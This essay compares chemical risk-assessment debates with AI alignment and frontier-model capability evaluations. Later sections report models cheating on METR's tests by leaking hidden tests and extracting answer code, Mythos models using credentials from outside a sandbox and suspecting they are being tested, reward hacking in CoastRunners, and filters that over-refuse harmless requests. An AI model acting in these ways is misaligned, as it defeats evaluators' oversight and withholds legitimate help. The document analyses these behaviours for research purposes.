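He also doubts that scientists can foresee the consequences of their errors, because these depend on what an official does with the result. If scientists overestimate a flood risk, for example, the government might improve its evacuation plans or move a whole town. Unnecessary regulation can damage health as well as profits, since it uses money that might have saved lives elsewhere. He asks what political authority scientists have to decide such matters for everyone else.

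Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, replied that formal methods still leave assessors with discretionary choices, such as which models to include and how many. An assessor who includes every conceivable model will have little useful to say, but one who includes only a few may leave out the right one. They agreed with MacGillivray that philosophers had used too simple a picture of regulation, with health on one side and industry's costs on the other. To his question about authority, they answered that scientists could use the values of elected officials or of the law that set up the agency instead of their own.

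This reply refutes the claim that an assessment can be completely value-free, but it does not show that Douglas's pathologists should have resolved borderline cases according to the consequences of error. They could have recorded those cases as borderline, and an assessor could have calculated the risk with and without them. This would have taken little work and let officials see how much the result depended on the classification. It becomes impractical when an assessment contains dozens of such choices. Somebody then has to decide which ones to show, and a sensible person would show those most likely to change the decision.

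MacGillivray notes that agencies often settle such choices by rule, which moves the responsibility for weighing errors from individual analysts to institutions. He thinks institutions are better placed to weigh them because they have more time, expertise and authority. His view here is close to that of Hicks and colleagues.

### Whether the argument defeats the 1983 distinction

The first two steps of Rudner's argument still hold after all these replies. Nobody in the debate denies that scientists can be wrong or that the evidence needed for action depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey and MacGillivray want somebody other than the assessor to make that judgment. The third step fails as a general claim, because scientists can often report a probability or a range of estimates instead of accepting a hypothesis.

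Douglas is also right that scientists make uncertain choices at earlier stages, but whether officials can weigh the possible errors, which she denies, depends on how much the scientists disclose. Scientists have a duty to consider foreseeable harm, and they can often fulfil it by disclosing a doubtful choice or following a public rule. The conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. Values affect the choices that scientists cannot avoid or fully report, but scientists do not have to supply those values themselves.

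Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concluded that nobody can claim risk assessment is value-free, and that the regulatory process must change to allow for this. The Red Book committee had already accepted the first point in 1983, when it counted risk assessment policy as part of risk assessment. Her argument therefore defeats the strict reading of the Red Book, in which assessors supply pure facts and officials supply all the values. It leaves intact the committee's conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, which never required assessment to be value-free.

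People can reasonably demand that an agency correct omissions in an assessment that contains such judgments, and the agency can do so without having to show that its scientists have no values. The EPA's work on dioxin is an example. In 1994, a draft from the agency again found no safe threshold for dioxin. The journal Science (2000) reported that the EPA's Science Advisory Board praised much of the draft but returned two key chapters, complaining that they mixed science with policy and left out other hypotheses and contrary data. The agency rewrote its summary and added a chapter explaining how it had reached its conclusions about the combined risk from dioxin-like chemicals.

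Douglas and the committee do conflict on one point. Under the cut-off formula, the more valuable a chemical is to the economy, the more a false alarm costs, so the evidence of danger should be stronger before anyone restricts it. If pathologists and assessors follow this reasoning, they will classify a growth as a tumour when the chemical is worthless but classify the same growth as harmless when an industry depends on the chemical. The committee had warned against this kind of influence.

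The committee had the better position on this point, because caution that enters at several stages is easy to count more than once. Suppose that the pathologist counts all 20 borderline growths as tumours because missing one would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. The assessor uses that count to calculate a probability of harm. An official who also considers a missed hazard nine times as bad then compares the probability with a cut-off of 10 percent. The official doesn't know that the pathologist has already applied the same preference, so it counts twice. An agency can avoid this by setting a general rule for borderline growths in advance, reporting how many there were, and leaving the official to weigh the drawbacks of restricting a particular chemical.

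## AI alignment: dividing the technical problem from the choice of values

Researchers who want AI systems to behave as people intend have divided their work into technical and normative parts, much as the Red Book committee divided chemical regulation. The comparison with the Red Book and Weinberg is this report's own, but some critics of the division draw on the same older debates, particularly Douglas's argument about inductive risk.

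### Gabriel's two questions and Christiano's narrower aim

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, divided the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles to encode, if any. Gabriel's example of a technical failure was a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

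The normative part is difficult even for a system that serves only one person. The system could follow the person's instructions, their intentions, their interests, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the preferences they would have after better reflection. It could also follow moral values the person does not share. These options can conflict, for example when a gambler asks for help placing one more bet.

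The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower aim. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), he called a system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). Under this definition, a system that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. Christiano left out the problem of working out which actions are right. He thought a broader definition would include problems that were much less urgent and probably needed different techniques.

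He admitted that "what H wants" is unclear and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. His definition therefore leaves some philosophy on the technical side, much as the Red Book left some policy choices inside risk assessment. It leaves others to decide who may be an operator and what operators may ask for. Because a system perfectly aligned with a swindler would help commit fraud, participants in SCAI, a conference on AI in Singapore, called aligning systems to users' intent "a double-edged sword."

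### The case for dividing the work

The boat race shows why it is useful to separate the technical problem from the choice of values. Everyone agreed on what the boat should do, so moral philosophy would not have fixed the problem. If researchers had to settle ethics before working on such failures, they would never begin. Even a society that agreed on its values would gain little from that agreement if nobody could make an AI system follow them.

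A second argument is that one method can serve many value systems. Gabriel called the strong version of this idea the "simple thesis", which holds that researchers can solve the technical problem first and "load" whatever values they like later. If this is true, engineers do not have to choose values for everyone else.

Current training methods give the thesis some support. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters rank a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging, using a list of principles people have written. Someone who dislikes the principles can write different ones and repeat the procedure.

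Gabriel doubted that the simple thesis was entirely true. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a total reward, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights are harder to fit in, because they are supposed to hold even when violating them would increase the total. If a system earns 1 point for each person it helps and loses 10 for each lie, it will lie whenever doing so lets it help at least 11 more people. A larger penalty would raise that number but still not forbid lying. Programmers can add strict constraints, but according to Gabriel, the most promising method required them to specify the constraints completely in advance, and even then systems obeyed them only approximately.

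Written principles weaken this objection, because a developer can now state a right in ordinary language. But training still converts judgments about those principles into a score for the model to maximise, so it may suit some moral theories better than others.

Gabriel also considered systems that learn values by observing people. Someone has to decide whom the systems should observe, and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Facts about what people do cannot establish what they ought to do. He concluded that being open to many values is a good goal for AI design, but that developers may have to pursue it deliberately. This seems the most defensible version of the division, since it does not assume that every technical method is neutral.

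### A filter with two settings

An invented example shows where measurement ends and value judgments begin. A developer tests a filter that blocks harmful requests to a chatbot. Of a million test requests, 1,000 are harmful. The filter has two settings, A and B, and B is stricter.

| | No filter | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 0 | 900 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
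| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | – | 8.3% | 1.0% |

Let m be the cost of missing a harmful request and r the cost of a wrongful refusal. Setting A costs 100m + 10,000r, and setting B costs 10m + 100,000r. B is at least as good as A if 90m ≥ 90,000r, or

m ≥ 1,000r

Choosing B therefore implies that one missed harmful request is at least as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. The cut-off formula from the dioxin debate gives the same ratio, because one in 1,001 of the additional requests B blocks is harmful.

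Choosing A over no filter implies only that a missed request is at least as bad as about 11 refusals. A developer who compares B only with no filter will get a ratio of 101 and may overrate B, because A provides most of B's benefit with a tenth of the refusals.

The numbers in the table are measurements, but no test can determine whether turning away 1,000 people with innocent questions is as bad as helping one person do harm. Measurement still affects which choice a given value judgment supports. Suppose that only 100 requests in a million are harmful in everyday use, and that the filter's error rates stay the same. Moving from A to B would then stop 9 more harmful requests and wrongly block about 90,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. A developer who considers one missed harmful request as bad as 2,000 wrongful refusals should choose B in the test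 conditions and A in everyday use.

The formula also treats all harmful requests alike. B might be worth its drawbacks if most of the 90 additional requests were for help making a nerve agent, but probably not if they were for insults. The developer could record how serious each request is, but ranking them requires another value judgment.

The word "harmful" brings values into the counts themselves. Suppose that the million requests include 5,000 questions about lethal doses of common medicines. They might come from nurses, worried parents or poisoners, and the people who labelled the test called them all harmless. Setting A blocks 1,000 of them and setting B blocks 4,000. If the developer now relabels them as harmful, the results change as follows:

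| | Medicine questions labelled harmless | Medicine questions labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped by A | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,900 of 6,000 (32%) |
| Harmful requests stopped by B | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 4,990 of 6,000 (83%) |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked by A | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked by B | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| Extra refusals for each extra harmful request stopped by B | 1,000 | 28 |

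The filter has not changed, but A now looks like a poor choice and B a good one. The average "harmful" request is now less dangerous, but a manager who saw only the totals, and didn't know about the new labels, could not allow for that.

The labelling rule therefore corresponds to what the Red Book called risk assessment policy, and the choice of setting to risk management. The committee's remedy would work here too. The developer could write the rule for borderline requests before the test, publish it, and report the results with and without those requests. This would also help keep labellers and managers from counting the same caution twice, as pathologists and officials could have done with the rat livers.

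### Amazon's facial recognition and "hard choices"

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a real dispute over a similar setting. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition system, Rekognition, to search a collection of arrest photographs for members of Congress. The system falsely matched 28 of them. About 40 percent of those were people of colour, a disproportionate share, and the ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the level of certainty required for a match, lower than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

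Further tests could measure how many false matches the system makes and how many real ones it misses at each threshold, but could not determine whether Amazon should sell police a system whose threshold they can set too low. Amazon offered a slider for the threshold and advice on how to set it for different uses. Dobbe and colleagues thought some of the thresholds seemed arbitrary, and doubted that the slider was enough to establish agreement among everyone with a stake in the system.

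They argued that developers face such choices when they design, train and deploy a system, so nobody can settle the values once at the start. In a longer paper with the same title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguished normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under normative uncertainty, there is an answer that the system has not yet learned, such as whether its operator prefers apples or oranges. Under normative indeterminacy, people have no agreed standard, so there is nothing yet for the system to learn. In their view, researchers who try to infer people's preferences from behaviour assume that they face only normative uncertainty.

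The term "hard choices" in the title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better and they are not equally good, but people can still compare them and have reason to care which they choose. Dobbe and colleagues wanted developers to give the people affected ways to object throughout the process. They wrote in 2019 that not building the system should remain an option if objections persist.

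Their argument is strongest for systems like Rekognition, which affect people who never agreed to use them. It does not show that technical research has to wait, because the boat would go round in circles whatever anyone decided about policing. Even after full consultation, somebody still has to set the threshold or withdraw the product.

### Value judgments inside technical results

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that even purely technical alignment research depends on values. One reason, following Douglas, is that the research is uncertain and wrongly declaring a system aligned could do great harm. The other is that researchers make "mixed claims", empirical claims containing a term that presupposes a value judgment, such as "This training method makes a model more harmless".

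In an influential 2022 study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, Bai, Jones and colleagues let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They considered this sufficient for exploring "technical alignment", but acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help in deciding how a model should behave. Dung points out that a different definition could change the technical finding. Users may give low ratings to long, nuanced answers that would help them more. A training method might then succeed if "helpful" means what users rate highly, but do worse if it means what benefits them.

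Researchers could respond by making their claims conditional, saying, for example, that if "harmless" means what these raters accept, then the method makes models more harmless. Dung allows that this may be possible in principle but says that researchers rarely do it. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies he describes identifies an assumption as ethical or normative. He chose this small sample himself, and he concedes that only a comprehensive review could show how common the practice is.

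The literature survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found less research on the normative side of alignment than on the technical side, and most of the normative work was conceptual and did not lead to usable procedures. It describes dividing the two sides as convenient for limiting a paper's scope, but says the division obscures how they interact. A second survey, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), found that researchers often did not specify which values or norms they meant, or whose, and rarely gave theoretical reasons for their design choices.

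These are mainly complaints about how researchers report their work, and better reporting would answer many of them. In the filter example, researchers would need to add one column to a table. They cannot report every combination in a study with dozens of such assumptions, so Dung recommends stating the most important and controversial assumptions.

### LaCroix's objection to the division itself

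LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that dividing alignment into technical and normative parts leaves out much of what goes wrong. He starts from the economic theory of principals and agents, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent. When the agent is an AI system, trouble has three sources. The system's formal objective may be a poor substitute for the real goal, people may be unable to see or check what it does, or the people it affects may want different things. In his view, both parts of alignment mainly concern the first.

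He illustrates all three with software that predicts where crime will occur. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but developers train the software on arrest records, which reflect where police have been as much as where crimes happened. Its predictions lead to more police in the same neighbourhoods, who make more arrests there, and the new records then appear to confirm the predictions. The residents are the most affected but have the least power to correct this.

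LaCroix's criticism of the division is somewhat unfair. Gabriel included the problem of evaluating systems whose abilities exceed our own in the technical part, and he also asked who has the right to choose a system's values. But a company could choose good values, encode them well and still withhold its test results from the people affected. LaCroix is right that the division has no obvious place for this problem, since it is neither an engineering failure nor a disagreement about which values to encode.

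He also claims that for sufficiently complex goals, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle. Measuring the gap between a system's objective and the true goal would require a formal statement of the true goal, and anyone who had one could use it as the objective. This claim goes too far, because people can often recognise a failure they could not have defined in advance, as anyone watching the boat could. Such judgments measure misalignment partially, though they do not add up to a complete score. He is right, however, that even with good measurements, developers have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what to give up for it, and they cannot settle those questions from the filter's error rates.

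### What "AI safety" includes

The definition of AI safety also affects what researchers measure. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect many safety researchers to agree in the abstract, but argue that in practice people in the field often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Either usage makes work on bias, privacy and misinformation seem marginal.

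They want researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms to work together more closely, and both groups to take part in political discussions of AI safety. The boundaries between fields influence who works with whom and whom governments consult as experts. Jasanoff had made a similar point about the boundary between science and policy.

In the filter example, a developer concerned only with catastrophes might count missed requests about weapons and ignore most of the others. Under the broader definition, some wrongful refusals could also be safety failures. For example, if the filter mostly blocked people who write in a particular dialect, the developer would have to report that as a harm.

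The broader definition makes it harder to exclude a harm just because another group of researchers studies it. But people must still decide what counts as a harm and how to compare harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Comparing a small chance of catastrophe with frequent discrimination requires deciding how much of one is as bad as a given amount of the other, much as with missed requests and refusals. Christiano's reason for defining alignment narrowly also applies here, since problems that need different techniques may be easier to solve separately.

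### Three open questions and Weinberg's three senses

Alignment researchers face all three kinds of questions that Weinberg called trans-scientific: those that would cost too much to answer, those whose subject matter is too variable, and those that concern values.

*How often will a system fail badly in situations that nobody has tested?* This is mainly a question of the first kind. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion requests takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. Developers can run tests far more cheaply than toxicologists can raise mice, so the number alone may not be an obstacle. Making the tests resemble what the system will encounter is harder. *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, a workshop report by Koch, Paaßen and Herbert, describes participants' concern that a formal safety specification may always miss some rare situations, such as those caused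 by hacking. Such a situation resembles a reactor accident that the engineers left out of their accident tree, and billions of successful tests may not reveal it.

What a particular person wants a system to do is mainly a question of the second kind. Researchers can estimate what most people prefer, but an assistant has to act for one person, as Kennedy had to predict what one man would do. Dobbe and colleagues note that the relevant behaviour may be hard to observe and that observing it may raise surveillance concerns. An assistant can at least ask, and its operator usually has no reason to mislead it. Christiano expected an aligned system to weigh the importance of the decision against the annoyance of being asked. Research can therefore make progress on this question, even if people remain unpredictable.

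Whose values a system should follow when people disagree is a question of value. Gabriel thought the main task was to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the true moral theory. Surveys can measure how many people support a principle, but they can't settle when a majority may overrule a minority. LaCroix observes that standard training on human feedback mostly aligns models with average preferences and smooths over legitimate disagreement. A developer who responds to disagreement by averaging more ratings has therefore already decided that the system should follow average preferences.

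## AI capability thresholds: the choices inside a safety evaluation

Developers cannot count the attacks that a new model will make possible, so they test related abilities and then judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. That judgment is a risk assessment, and the decision to release, restrict or hold back the model is risk management. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones, and another threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

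### From test results to a finding

Developers write most of these thresholds in words. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The definition of Critical in cybersecurity, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats, has two alternatives. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. To apply such a sentence to a model, testers have to make a series of choices:

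| Step | Choices that a careful tester could make either way |
|---|---|
| Interpret the threshold | How much help is "meaningful", and how many systems are "many" |
| Pick the tasks | Written questions, simulated tasks or real laboratory work |
| Pick the version of the model | With or without safeguards, and with how many tools |
| Score the attempts | Whether cheating is a success, a failure or neither |
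| Calculate an estimate | Which statistical model to use, and whether to count people who dropped out |
| Compare it with the threshold | Whether to use the best estimate or an upper limit |
| Decide when the evidence is unclear | Whether to treat the threshold as crossed |

Which version of a model is tested matters because one model can be released as several products. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5, with safeguards that block work in dangerous fields, and as Mythos 5, which lacks them and went only to a few trusted partners. Testing without safeguards is the conservative choice because someone may find a way around them.

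Testers also have to decide how far to trust a good result, because a model, unlike a rat in a toxicology study, may recognise that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its November 2026 model, Mythos 5.2, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

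### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, and then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time. The "50% time horizon" is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple curve of this kind is

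p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

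| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least about 24 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

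An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at four-hour tasks and 20 at 16-hour tasks:

| | Four-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 14 | 8 |
| Cheating | 4 | 8 |
| Honest failures | 2 | 4 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 70 and 40 percent, and the curve through them gives a time horizon of 10 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 34 hours, and counting them as successes gives 171. The last two figures lie far beyond the longest task in the test, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve, as estimates of cancer risk at low doses do. METR's own tests had few long tasks, even after METR (2026) increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228, in January 2026. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several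 of the most informative long tasks.

Each rule is defensible for some purpose. METR's standard rule makes sense because a model that looks up the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so the rule probably understates its ability. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability to do research, though someone worried about cyberattacks might reasonably count the ability to break into the test environment. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

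In the language of chemical regulation, METR's standard rule is the least conservative of the three because it gives the lowest estimate. But METR chose it in advance and applies it to every model, which is the main thing the Red Book committee wanted from a guideline. All three rules give similar estimates when models rarely cheat, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the choice of rule largely determined the result. The confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because each is calculated under a single scoring rule. The interval for the standard rule ends at 40 hours, well below the estimate under either alternative.

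METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models. Using this evidence was reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which threshold tests should detect. METR did publish all three figures, so readers can see how much the scoring rule mattered, which they could not do for the borderline growths in the rat livers.

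### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's advice helps someone working at a laboratory bench, which tests on a computer do not show. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

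| Result | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Whether AI significantly helped with cell culture therefore depends on whether the analysis includes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Both analyses are standard. Including everyone preserves the random assignment, while including only regular attenders gives a better idea of what AI does for people who persist.

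Hong and colleagues also chose to reduce the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials they had supplied made the original hard to reach. They did this after the study but before learning who had been in which group, which protects against choosing a criterion because it gives a preferred answer.

Only nine people finished the core sequence, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Other measures were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI got further at 21 of 22 stages of the work, and a statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

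### What "no significant difference" shows

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the sequence. The trial would need only about 75 people per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Because success was much rarer, the trial could detect only very large effects. Even if AI had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 73 percent chance of finding a significant difference.

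The number needed for a smaller effect follows from the usual approximation for comparing two proportions,

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of people in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Suppose that AI raises success 1.4-fold, from 6.6 to 9.2 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual two-sided 95 percent level, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so n is about 1,640. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used would need about 1,290. Their groups had 76 and 77. As with Weinberg's mice, small effects need very large experiments.

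The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help. For the core sequence, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, which some people had feared. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

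Whether the help was "meaningful", the word in OpenAI's threshold, is one of Dung's mixed claims, part fact and part value judgment. Hong and colleagues note that people have not agreed on what counts as meaningful. The pooled estimate shows how much the definition matters. The probabilities below assume that the uncertainty around the estimate roughly follows a lognormal distribution. The last two columns apply the cut-off formula from the dioxin debate.

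| Help is "meaningful" if it multiplies success by more than | Probability | Threshold crossed, if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm? | Threshold crossed, if the two are equally bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | 41% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 13% | Yes | No |
| 2.5 | 3% | No | No |

The same data can thus support either finding, depending on two choices that no laboratory experiment can settle. The outcome in the nitrosamine example likewise depended on the choice of models.

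The trial's tasks also differ from a real threat. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which would have made success easier. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. The researchers warned against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

### OpenAI's "High" and "cannot rule out"

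When the evidence is this uncertain, the result depends on who has to prove what. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High capability in biology and activated the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, though it admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards. The next month, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating and justified it in almost the same words.

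The trial does not contradict these ratings, although its AI group used GPT-5 in the final weeks. OpenAI asked whether it could be confident that its models were not dangerous, whereas Hong and colleagues tested whether AI produced a detectable improvement. A trial too small to detect a 1.4-fold improvement cannot provide that confidence. In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity organisation NTI praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

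OpenAI was cautious again on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It extended its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

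This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, and later tests supported the original caution. Still, generalizing from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems took judgment. By not waiting for more examples, OpenAI accepted a greater chance of a false alarm. Its reason is easy to understand, since a missed danger could lead to attacks on other people's computers, while a false alarm mainly wastes time.

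False alarms do hinder users, though. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. According to Help Net Security, the broadly available Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, although it blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing. A developer's caution may therefore slow a researcher who is looking for a vaccine.

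OpenAI's critics have objected less to its cautious ratings than to the safeguard requirements that follow from them. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework generally doesn't specify how much assurance safeguards must provide, so it commits the company to little. Another, *ChatGPT Agent*, called the required security standard vague and argued that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

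OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 (*Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers and restricted access, and judged that these safeguards together reduced the risk enough. A developer that is strict in deciding whether a model is dangerous can still be lenient in deciding whether its safeguards are adequate, and the second decision matters just as much to anyone who might be attacked.

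### Anthropic's findings on weapons and research

Anthropic has placed the burden of proof differently for CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Anthropic explained that the model still had several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limited the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Under this approach, a model stays below the threshold while it has an important known weakness, whereas OpenAI's approach to Astra counts a model that performs well enough as possibly Critical until somebody shows otherwise.

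Anthropic's reasoning is better than pointing to a lack of proof, because a known weakness is evidence that the model cannot do something. The argument holds only while the weakness would stop an attacker, and a team of experts might supply the judgment the model lacks.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the evidence Anthropic gave in November for its newest model. Expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on two research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said it would have been impossible in the time available. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

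Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that he could not tell what higher number would have changed it. This is a serious problem for a threshold. If Anthropic had announced in advance that a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing, outsiders could have disputed the number but also checked whether the company kept to it. No single score captures the ability to make a new weapon, but Anthropic could still state in advance which combination of results would be enough.

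Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical, but people can still interpret it differently. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that its measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. For Mythos 5.2, according to Mowshowitz, the estimated acceleration was 1.88-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations reached 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that the model did not double the pace of its research. Mowshowitz replied that nobody could say this with confidence given those figures.

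Both sides could cite the same estimate because they were using different rules. The best estimate is below 2 but the upper limit is above 2, so a developer could not have ruled out a doubling if required to. Using an upper confidence limit, as the EPA does, would also have put the model over the threshold. If we treat the 32 recalculations as a 32 percent probability, the cut-off formula implies that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed if a missed crossing is at least slightly more than twice as bad as a false alarm. The words "sustained" and "attribute to AI" also require judgment, since a company may speed up for other reasons, such as buying more computers.

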